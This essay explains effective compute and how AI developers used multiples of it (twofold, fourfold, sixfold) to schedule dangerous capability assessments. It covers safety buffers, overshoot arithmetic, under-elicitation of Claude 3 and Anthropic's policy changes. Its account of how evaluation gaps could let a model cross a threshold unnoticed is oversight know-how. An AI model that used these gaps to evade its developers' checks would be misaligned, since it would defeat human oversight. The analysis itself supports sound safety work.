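# Effective compute as the unit for spacing dangerous capability assessments

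## What effective compute measures and why assessments need an interval

Effective compute measures how far one AI model has advanced beyond another. It starts from the amount of computation used to train a model and adjusts that figure upwards for any improvement in method that made the training more efficient. Researchers devised it to study the history of machine learning. AI companies later used it to decide when a new model had advanced far enough beyond the last one they tested to require new tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three leading developers, adopted testing intervals of this kind in 2023 and 2024, but the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has one.

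### What an assessment involves

A dangerous capability assessment is a round of tests and analysis to find out whether a model could enable severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. The most common dangers in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. The company runs an assessment to learn how close a model is to these thresholds.

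The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes both quick and demanding assessments in its overview of practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Testers may only need to run a new model through automated benchmarks and check whether it scores below an older model that they have already cleared. If it does not, they can test for a particular skill that experts think stands between a novice and a real attack, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding method is a simulation, in which novices work through a stand-in for the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model helps. Automated tests finish quickly but often give a partial picture. Simulations and red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful help out of a model, need people and take longer.

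How much longer depends on the test. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) expected red-teaming by world-class experts in the relevant threat to take "at least many dozens of hours" per topic. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because it applied to checks before the release of a more dangerous class of model, not to the periodic tests.

Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show what the model can do, so testers often need a special version. According to METR, they may fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, chosen set of examples) so that it stops refusing or performs better on the task, and they may give it tools such as the ability to run code. Half-trained models are also hard to test because they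 have not yet gone through the later stages of training that make their abilities usable. Anthropic committed to fine-tuning such models for the tests, and said that serious evaluations may be very time-consuming because they need fine-tuning.

The company's record suggests that this worry was justified. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days after a three-month deadline, having used the extra time to improve elicitation. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic then lengthened the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. A company has other reasons to want a longer deadline, but this explanation is easier to believe because the missing techniques were awkward to admit.

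Quick tests have also become less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities early. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that developers could for a time cite benchmark scores as an upper limit on what their models could do, but that this was failing by early 2026 as models reached the top of the tests. A model that passes every quick test has to go on to the more expensive ones. The written analysis has grown too. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment alone (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend), though these pages cover safeguards as well as abilities.

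Developers cannot repeat dangerous capability assessments after every training step. Testing only before release is not enough either, because someone could steal a dangerous model while it is still in the laboratory. Developers therefore test at intervals and accept the risk of overshoot, which occurs when a model passes a capability threshold between rounds. Anthropic tried to limit overshoot by designing its tests to trigger somewhat below the real threshold, which left a safety buffer. Both the intervals and the buffer require some way to measure the distance between rounds.

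### The parts of the unit

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step in response to data. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) is the training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> a week. At that rate, about 53,000 chips would have to run nonstop for a week to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. They also note that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, which makes it easier to schedule tests.

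Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, one small piece at a time. The standard measure of its success is the pretraining loss. Testers take text the model has not seen, note the probability *p* it gave to each piece that actually came next, and average −ln *p*. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a probability of one half and zero for certainty. Some researchers report the same quantity as log-perplexity.

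Log-perplexity can be compared between models only if they are all measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed dataset from its own codebase.

Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do for a user.

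The last part is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a training method needs to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute.

### Putting the parts together

Suppose that the last model a company assessed took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The next one takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the company trains it by a new method that needs half as much compute for the same result. To match the new model by the old method, the company would have had to spend 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is the new model's effective compute. Its effective-compute multiple, the ratio to the last model assessed, is four:

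effective-compute multiple = growth in training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency = 2 × 2 = 4

A company whose interval is a fourfold increase in effective compute would now need a new assessment, even though its count of operations had only doubled. A footnote to Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses this arithmetic, counting a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

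In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined a model's effective compute as roughly the amount of compute needed to train it without any advances in pretraining or fine-tuning methods. Because that training run never happens, the company had to estimate the amount from something it could observe. It proposed tracking how capabilities scale, for example by using cross-entropy loss on a test set (the averaged −ln *p* from above). The estimate is then the compute the older method would have needed to reach the new model's loss.

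The definition includes improvements in fine-tuning, but the example uses the loss at the end of pretraining, which cannot reflect them. Anthropic covered this gap with a second trigger, a round of tests every three months regardless of compute.

### Where the idea came from

The term "effective compute" goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper that sought to measure progress in algorithms separately from growth in computing power. It took AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as its baseline. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of images, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so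 the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated how much "effective training compute" had grown between 2012 and 2018, a calculation they called more speculative than the rest. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs by the 25-fold improvement in efficiency at AlexNet's level, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase. To explain the figure, they imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and a little tuning, but no new ideas. Anthropic's definition is similar, but it uses the company's own earlier technique in place of the methods of 2012.

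The product is easy to compute but hard to check, because nobody could run the methods of 2012 at millions of times their original scale. The factor of 25 also came from only one modest level of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown thought it was probably too low, partly because their approach could not count algorithmic advances that make an ability possible for the first time. Even within image classification, the rate is uncertain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a later estimate in which the compute requirement halved every nine months. Over two years, a 16-month halving time gives a gain of 2.8 times, while a nine-month halving time gives 6.3. With a fourfold interval, a company that added no chips would therefore need a new assessment within those two years at the faster rate but not at the slower one.

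People who use effective compute know that it is a crude measure. *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation, says that it reduces algorithmic advances to a single dimension but is still a useful abstraction, and mentions that major AI labs have adopted it in strategic planning. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than plain training compute, but much harder to measure.

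### Why the interval is a multiple

The interval between assessments works better as a multiple of compute than as a fixed number of operations. For a model that began at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, adding 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> is a fourfold increase and may well bring new abilities. For one that began at 10<sup>26</sup>, the same addition is a 3% increase, which hardly anyone would notice. If a company assessed its model after every additional 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, growing from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> would take 333 assessments, nearly all of them pointless. With a fourfold interval, it would take five.

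Work from 2020, which Hernandez and Brown cite, found that the loss of language models follows a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude. Under a power law, multiplying compute by four cuts the loss by the same proportion from any starting point, whereas adding a fixed amount cuts it by less and less as compute grows. Equal ratios of compute therefore correspond to comparable reductions in loss, but the power law does not establish whether they also correspond to comparable increases in the ability to help build a weapon.

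Efficiency gains are ratios. If a training run needs half the compute for the same result, the number of operations saved depends on the size of the run, so a unit that combines efficiency with compute more or less has to multiply the two.

Because the interval is set as a multiple of effective compute, the time between assessments depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's footnote, which is an illustration and not a measurement, a model line grows fourfold in about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast (81-fold a year), fourfold growth would take less than four months. Assessments would then come closer together without any change to the policy, but the expert work and fine-tuning would take as long as before.

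## The first commitments: every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase

Anthropic was the first developer to commit to spacing its capability assessments by effective compute. Version 1.0 of its policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a twofold interval three months later, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a sixfold interval in May 2024.

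| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Growth in effective compute | Fourfold | More than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Sixfold |
| Tests during training | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Calendar clause | Every three months | None for tests; monthly internal report | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
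| Wording | "will conduct" | "will be running", "would include" | "are aiming to" |
| Definition of the unit | Compute needed without better techniques | None | Performance measure built on scaling laws |

### What has to grow

A smaller multiple means more assessments. If a company's models grew a thousandfold in effective compute, it would need about ten rounds of assessment at OpenAI's interval, five at Anthropic's and four at Google DeepMind's. This comparison assumes that all three companies measure effective compute in the same way, but their documents contain little evidence that they do.

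Anthropic's unit is the amount of computation that the older techniques would have needed. In a footnote, Google DeepMind instead defined effective compute as a measure of a model's performance. This measure uses scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. These inputs overlap, because model size and dataset size largely determine compute, and Google gave no formula for combining them. OpenAI did not define the term. An outsider can't tell from these documents whether a model that counts as a fourfold advance at one company would count as fourfold at another.

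Google estimates in its footnote that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The arithmetic works if a developer splits the extra compute about equally between a bigger model and more data. Training compute grows roughly with the product of model size and data, so each would grow by the square root of six, or about 2.45. If the model only doubled in size, the data would have to triple. Anyone used to comparing models by size may therefore think a sixfold increase is a bigger step than it is. The conversion leaves out algorithmic progress, however, and a company with much better methods could reach sixfold without enlarging its model. Google cautioned that there is no direct relationship between effective compute and model size.

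OpenAI also added a "major algorithmic breakthrough" as a trigger. Effective compute is usually understood to include better algorithms, which makes this trigger redundant. OpenAI didn't explain the addition or say what counts as major. It may have wanted to cover advances whose size nobody had yet measured, which would be sensible. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI listed finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency as an example of what a fully autonomous AI researcher could do, and placed that ability at its highest risk level. The company evidently considered a twofold gain serious research. One such discovery, with no extra chips, would bring a model right up to OpenAI's threshold for effective compute.

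### Tests during training

The most demanding part of Anthropic's clause is that it covers models still in training. The company promised an evaluation "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". Suppose the last model it assessed took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and the next run, using the same methods, will take 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic would have to test the unfinished model at 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 40% of the way through. With a twofold interval, the tests would fall at 20%, 40% and 80%.

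These percentages are based on treating a half-trained model as equal to a finished model with the same compute, which isn't quite right. Anthropic warned that performance may not rise in step with compute mid-run. It relied on its safety buffer and the fine-tuning it did for the tests to compensate. It expected to change the procedure as it learned more, for example by adjusting the difficulty of the tasks, and thought it might have to do the full fine-tuning each time at high safety levels.

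OpenAI also promised to test models before, during and after training, including checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). It planned to test both the base model, with prompts tailored to the danger in question, and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

Google DeepMind's framework does not mention unfinished models, so readers must decide whether it requires testing them. In the example above, a company that tested only the finished model would leave a tenfold gap between tests, so a strict reading of "every 6x" seems to require a test during training. The question matters because a thief could steal a half-trained model too.

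In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and found its monitoring during training "decently strong". They were less impressed with its post-release measures, where they found only automated detection of vulnerabilities.

### The calendar clauses

Anthropic's second trigger, a round of tests every three months, was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind also used a figure of three months, but it aimed to test "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress", which could mean an amount of progress rather than elapsed time. If a team did no fine-tuning for half a year, Anthropic would still have to run two rounds of tests, while Google DeepMind could argue that it didn't have to run any.

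OpenAI set no calendar interval for tests. Its Preparedness team, which ran them, had to report every month to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board, any of whom could change the frequency. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the team carries out "regular monthly evaluations", but the framework does not commit OpenAI to them.

If effective compute had grown steadily, the three-month clause would have triggered most of the tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At the ninefold yearly rate that Anthropic later used as an illustration, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase almost ten. Effective compute would have to grow more than 256-fold a year for a fourfold increase to take less than three months. The compute clause matters mainly when a single run uses far more effective compute than the last model. If the tenfold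 run in the example above lasted three months, it would pass the fourfold mark after about five weeks.

### How firmly each company committed itself

Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" the evaluations. If a test showed warning signs and the stronger security measures were not ready, the company would pause training and analyse the model. It could resume if it found that the test had been too conservative, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. However, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly.

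OpenAI's commitment is harder to interpret. The company said it would test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", and that this "would include" any increase of more than twofold. Read literally, the general standard is stricter than any fixed multiple, but it lets OpenAI decide which changes are trivial. The twofold clause is also loose, because a company could claim to meet it with one test after an eightfold jump.

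OpenAI's own summary of the framework was more definite. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes it as promising to evaluate all frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise describes the tests as taking place at least every twofold increase. The public therefore had good reason to expect a test at each doubling, although the framework itself does not quite promise one.

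Google DeepMind promised the least. It was only "aiming to" evaluate models at its intervals, and it called the framework exploratory and hoped to have it running by early 2025, well after publication. If a model triggered the alarm before safeguards were ready, Google would either pause development or deployment, or add further protocols, such as more precise tests.

Anthropic's clause was the strongest of the three, even though OpenAI's number was lower, because only Anthropic's combined a definition of the unit, an explicit rule for unfinished models, a fixed date and the word "will".

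### Other developers

Of the nine other companies in METR's comparison of safety policies, only the South Korean internet company NAVER also used a multiple to time its assessments. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* describes NAVER's framework, announced in June 2024, as the first of its kind in the country. It came out a month after Google DeepMind's and uses the same two figures, with an assessment every three months, or earlier after a sixfold increase.

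The English version of NAVER (2024) instead made the trigger a sixfold rise in "performance", and added that the amount of computing can serve as an indicator because larger systems usually perform better. A sixfold rise in performance is hard to define, since a model that scores 20% on a test cannot go on to score 120%. If the company used the amount of computing instead, it would count only operations and miss improvements in algorithms.

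NAVER also applied the interval only to the danger of losing control of an AI system. For misuse, including biochemical weapons, it sorted systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards, and set no interval. Like Google, it described quarterly evaluation as a goal. Its 2026 framework no longer has the clause.

In the versions of the policies that METR compares, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA set no timing or frequency for tests, and the other five companies tied theirs to something other than compute. Microsoft runs a first check at several stages of development and at least every six months, to keep up with gains from fine-tuning and tools. This is similar to Anthropic's policy, but with only the calendar clause and no compute clause. Amazon tests during training and before deployment. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to introduce a full system of dangerous capability tests once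 a model passed 50% on a public coding benchmark. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists training compute as one possible trigger for lighter tests, along with time and stages of development, but gives no figure.

### Why twofold, fourfold or sixfold

None of the three developers showed how it arrived at its number. Anthropic came closest, explaining that models come in discrete sizes, that testing them in mid-training takes effort, and that regular tests limit how far a model can overshoot. It also made the interval smaller than its sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue during the tests. That explains why the interval is below six, but not why it is four rather than three or five, and Anthropic didn't show how it derived the six either.

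Anthropic treated the fourfold interval as adjustable. It suggested that more dangerous models might warrant a test at every twofold increase, and it listed more frequent tests as a possible remedy if a model overshot. Both remarks make sense if Anthropic saw fourfold as a compromise between the burden of testing and the danger of missing something, and expected that compromise to shift as the danger grew.

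OpenAI did not explain why it chose a doubling. Its standard was to catch every non-trivial change, so it presumably thought that a doubling could bring one, but it offered no evidence. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained only that Google DeepMind would test often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. Almost any multiple could meet that aim if the tests were sensitive enough. A footnote in Google's framework took this approach, requiring tests that a model would pass while it was still at least sixfold in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of the threshold. The framework thus fitted the sensitivity of the tests to the interval but gave no basis for the interval itself.

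In an early online discussion of these policies, one reader asked why Anthropic had picked fourfold. The reader accepted that proper tests take a lot of work, but worried that a fourfold step could hide a great deal once models became very large, and wanted to know what a model with three times the training compute of GPT-4 could do. If GPT-4 had been the last model assessed, OpenAI's twofold interval would have required a test of such a model. Anthropic's compute clause would not have, and its three-month clause would have required one only when the next date came round.

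The number did not come from published outside advice either. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five weeks after Anthropic's policy, described tests at preset checkpoints during training and at regular intervals after release, but gave no multiple. It also recommended setting alarms below the most worrying thresholds. The government stressed that it was listing options, not prescribing them.

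METR is a more likely influence, because Anthropic thanked it (under its earlier name, ARC Evals) for substantial advice and Google DeepMind thanked it for its expertise. But METR's post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published the week after Anthropic's policy took effect, called only for procedures that catch warning signs promptly. It left the frequency of testing, like many other details, to be worked out later.

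A fourfold step appears in an example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems that METR (2024) released the following March, as an illustration of what a developer might do next with a model it has just tested. METR scored models by the length of task they could manage, measured in human working time. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought that scaling it up by as much as fourfold was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. It offered this as a very conservative bound and said that it did not feel able to defend any general rule for turning scores into precautions.

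To base its multiple on evidence, a developer would need to know how much dangerous ability a model gains with each doubling of effective compute. METR proposed experiments to measure how its own score rises with effective compute, but it still listed them as future work in March 2024, after two of the three companies had published their multiples.

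## How the interval, the buffer and the testing time fit together

Anthropic did not derive its fourfold interval, but it published enough of its 2023 evaluation protocol for a reader to check whether the numbers are consistent. The interval makes sense only alongside the safety buffer, which also has to cover the time testing takes and any ability the testers fail to bring out.

### The protocol step by step

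Anthropic sorted its models into safety levels, and in 2023 they were at level 2. The protocol was meant to give warning before a model reached level 3. A model was at level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

Before each training run, staff would forecast the new model's capabilities, including the chance that it would reach the next level. These forecasts would inform the leadership but not bind anyone. Once training began, testers would assess the model each time effective compute had grown fourfold. They could start with something as simple as a multiple-choice test and move on to a thorough one only if the model did well.

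With the intended sixfold buffer, a model that had only just set off the alarm would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Training would continue while the testers worked, presumably on a saved copy of the model.

If a test triggered and the security measures for level 3 were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If the measures were not ready, it would pause training. It could resume with new tests if the old ones had proved too conservative, meaning that they triggered more than sixfold early in effective compute. If the model really was close to level 3, the pause would last until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights (its parameters), and the company's leaders would decide whether to delete them.

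### The condition for avoiding overshoot

If a model becomes dangerous at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of effective compute, the alarm belongs at 10<sup>25</sup>. In the worst case that the protocol allows, the last model assessed was just under 10<sup>25</sup> and did not set off the alarm, so the next test is due at just under 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training continues during the test, and the model must still be below 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> when the testers report. Its effective compute can therefore grow by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 in that time.

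This assumes that the testers bring out everything the model can do. Suppose instead that their prompts and fine-tuning are mediocre, and the model performs like a fully elicited model with 1.2 times less effective compute. The alarm will then stay silent until the model reaches 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The next test comes at 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the model can grow by only 1.25 before it crosses the threshold. In general, a developer avoids overshoot if

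interval × growth during testing × missed elicitation < safety buffer

With a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer, growth during testing and missed elicitation must multiply to less than 1.5. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and the testers miss nothing, testing can take up to about 2.2 months. At 81-fold a year, the limit is 1.1 months. If the testers miss a factor of 1.2, these limits fall to 1.2 months and 0.6 months, and if they miss a factor of 1.5, no time remains for testing.

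Testers can easily miss a factor of 1.5. In 2024 Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about three each year. At that rate, testers whose techniques were four and a half months out of date would use up the entire allowance.

The arithmetic also depends on where the next interval begins. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) counts from the most recently tested model. If a developer instead counted from the model as it stood when testing ended, growth during testing would count twice. The model could then grow by a factor of only about 1.2 during each round of testing, and at the ninefold rate that growth takes 1.1 months.

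### How much the testers missed in practice

The *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that in Anthropic's first full round of tests under the policy, the largest Claude 3 model, Opus, did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design. A much stronger model should not normally fall behind its predecessor, and Anthropic took the result as a hint that its testers had not elicited Opus's full ability. It said the margin in its alarm levels was meant to account for this problem. The sixfold buffer therefore had to cover incomplete elicitation as well as the interval and the testing time, although Anthropic had explained the buffer's size only by comparison with the interval.

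*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a blunter assessment from the company's internal evaluation report: the testers had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model, and better fine-tuning and prompting could improve its capabilities "quite substantially". In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team accepted that the model had been significantly under-elicited, but argued that it was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have made it reach them.

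That is a fair defence of the Claude 3 result. The overshoot condition describes the worst case, where the last model was just below the alarm, and a model much further below it has more room. But the defence gets weaker as models approach the threshold, which is when a developer most needs the buffer.

It is also unclear when testers have done enough. Anthropic acknowledged that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability from training the model to have it. Its 2023 policy had drawn a line based on cost, counting a model as level 3 if post-training worth less than 1% of the total training cost could bring out the dangerous ability. The rule gave testers a budget, but they still could not know how much a thief with the same budget and better ideas would find.

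### The intervals in months

The table below converts the three developers' intervals into time and shows how long testing could take if each developer used Anthropic's sixfold buffer and elicitation were perfect. The two growth rates are illustrative figures from Anthropic's 2026 policy.

| Interval | Months between assessments at 9x a year | Months between assessments at 81x a year | Growth allowed during testing | Testing time at 9x a year | Testing time at 81x a year |
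|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3 | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 | 4.9 | 1 | None | None |

A twofold interval leaves the most room for error, but it requires a new round every 3.8 months at the slower rate. A team that took the full six months would have to start each round before finishing the previous one, so in practice the limit would be the team's capacity rather than the buffer.

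A sixfold interval uses up a sixfold buffer by the time testing begins. Google DeepMind combined this interval with alarms that were to sound at least sixfold in effective compute before the threshold. If it had set them at exactly sixfold, it would have had no time to test while training continued. It could have gained time by setting the alarms earlier, as "at least" permitted, or by stopping training during the tests. OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer, so nobody can do the same calculation for its twofold interval.

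Stopping training during the tests would remove growth from the condition, so a developer with a fourfold interval could use the whole factor of 1.5 for missed elicitation. But an expensive cluster of chips would then stand idle for weeks, which Anthropic designed the buffer to avoid.

In October 2024 Anthropic set a goal of finishing the tests, and deciding what to do about them, within about a month. In one month effective compute grows by a factor of 1.2 at the slower rate and 1.44 at the faster rate of 81-fold a year. Multiplied by the fourfold interval, these factors give 4.8 and 5.8, so a one-month round would have fitted inside a sixfold buffer at either rate. At the faster rate, however, the testers could have missed no more than about 4% of the model's effective compute. Anthropic had given up the sixfold buffer by the time it set the one-month goal.

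### Why a single training run is different

Yearly growth rates describe a series of models, each trained with more compute or better methods than the last. Within one run, the number of chips usually stays about the same, so training adds about the same number of operations each day. The total doubles between day 1 and day 2, doubles again by day 4, and doubles only once between day 45 and day 90. For the total to grow by half, the run must continue for half as long as it has already lasted.

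This can leave much less time than the table suggests. A three-month run to ten times the last model's effective compute passes the fourfold mark after about five weeks, and effective compute grows by another factor of 1.5 in the next 18 days. If the last model was just under the alarm, the testers have those 18 days to report, not 2.2 months. They have even less time for the first test when the jump from one model to the next is bigger. In a three-month run to forty times the last model's effective compute, the fourfold mark comes on day 9, and the testers have less than five days.

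If a run ends before effective compute has grown sixfold, the model cannot have crossed the threshold, even if the results arrive after training has finished. This assumes that the testers missed nothing and that the buffer really is sixfold.

An unfinished model may perform worse than its compute implies, as Anthropic warned. The test at the fourfold mark would then make the model look safer than it is, just as missed elicitation would, and some of its abilities might appear only near the end of the run. Full fine-tuning at every test would help, but it would slow the tests when testers may have only days.

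### Placing an alarm sixfold below a threshold

All of this assumes that testers can set an alarm sixfold below a threshold in effective compute. To do that, they would need to know how test scores rise with effective compute and what score a model would get at the threshold.

The buffer's real size depends on how fast test scores rise with effective compute. Suppose that a model at the threshold would score 80% on a test, and that the testers believe scores rise by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings, so they set the alarm at 54%. If scores actually rise by 20 points per doubling in this range, a score of 54% is only 1.3 doublings below the threshold, and the buffer is about 2.4-fold. A model that scored just below the alarm could then cross the threshold well before the next test, at four times the compute, even if the testers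 followed the protocol exactly.

To find the real slope, developers would have to test a series of models and extend the curve beyond the ability of any existing model. In May 2024 Anthropic still only hoped that the scaling laws for dangerous capabilities would be smooth enough for developers to predict when a model might acquire them. It also observed that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate.

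Anthropic set the alarms for Claude 3 by judgment. After talking to experts, it had concluded that it could not confidently define a strict pass mark, so it chose a low bar that would prompt a closer look. By Anthropic's description, the biological alarm would sound if people below expert level became more than 25% more accurate on bioweapons questions with the model than with Google alone, or if the model improved by 25% over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of questions. For the cyberattack alarm to sound, the model had to succeed in at least one of five attempts in two of six classes of expert task, and security researchers had to find its work worrying.

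That was a sensible way to proceed, but a 25% improvement over the previous model does not measure a distance in effective compute, and it gives little indication of how far the new model still has to go. The model card's account of these tests does not link the alarms to a factor of six.

Outsiders disagreed about which score was the alarm and which was the threshold. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic defined the threshold for autonomous replication as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. For Claude 3 it used success on half of five tasks as the alarm. A critic complained that the company had relabelled its threshold as an alarm. The Anthropic employee who commented on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* explained that staff called the alarm a "yellow line", the score above which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and the threshold a "red line". Another commenter concluded from the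 documents that the threshold referred to a broad class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and the alarm to five particular ones. On that reading, the commenter thought, either the alarm was a bad one or Anthropic considered those five tasks very easy for their class. The critic accepted the correction.

On this interpretation, the buffer could be real because easy tasks trigger an alarm early, but its size is unknown. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, guesses from a careful reading of the company's documents that the yellow line was perhaps meant to be at least sixfold below the red one.

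The uncertainty also affected what happened after a model triggered a test. To dismiss the test as too conservative, Anthropic had to decide that the model was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous capability, which required the same knowledge of the curve. Anthropic would have made that decision while training was paused and it was eager to resume.

### What replaced the buffer

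Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 and kept the fourfold interval. It explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require, but still called such predictions an aspirational goal.

In place of the buffer, Anthropic asked its staff to argue that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold unless widely accessible post-training methods improved surprisingly fast. The argument had to include informal forecasts of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. Like the overshoot condition, these forecasts address the dangers of missed elicitation and growth between tests. Anthropic also stopped fixing the alarm scores in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board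 to approve each one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would decide whether the argument was good enough.

The explanation was honest, since Anthropic had never shown that its buffer was sixfold. A forecast can also fit the case better than a fixed number. Staff can ask for a wider gap when scores are rising steeply, and they do not have to state an exact distance when a model fails even the simplest tasks. But the change removed the only figure against which anyone could check the interval. With a stated buffer, a reader could at least see that four was less than six and work out how much time remained for testing. After October 2024 the fourfold interval had no stated buffer beside it, and its safety depended on forecasts that Anthropic called informal and hoped to improve until it could rely on them for judgments about risk.

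*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted the new schedule for the time being. It argued that when models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, a recent test and a safety buffer would no longer be enough, and developers should test the final model before release. The post conceded that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

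### Stopping short of fourfold, and stopping at one

Anthropic introduced two more uses of effective compute in October 2024 and kept them in the May 2025 version. Under the first, if an assessment found a model just barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This was optional, since the wording was "may choose". The overshoot condition shows why a limit might be necessary. If a model is only twofold below the threshold, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes it past, so the limit would have to be less than twofold, with a margin for capabilities that elicitation missed. The officer therefore needs an estimate of the remaining distance, and Anthropic had just said that it could not specify such distances precisely.

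The second use applied when a model needed the stronger security of level 3 and Anthropic could not yet provide it. The company promised not to train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities" in the meantime, and defined this as "1x or more" in effective compute. Staff would compare the new model with the restricted one during pretraining, and pause when it reached 1x. If the restricted model took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the next run used a method that was twice as efficient, the new model would reach 1x after 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Staff who only counted operations would not pause until 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

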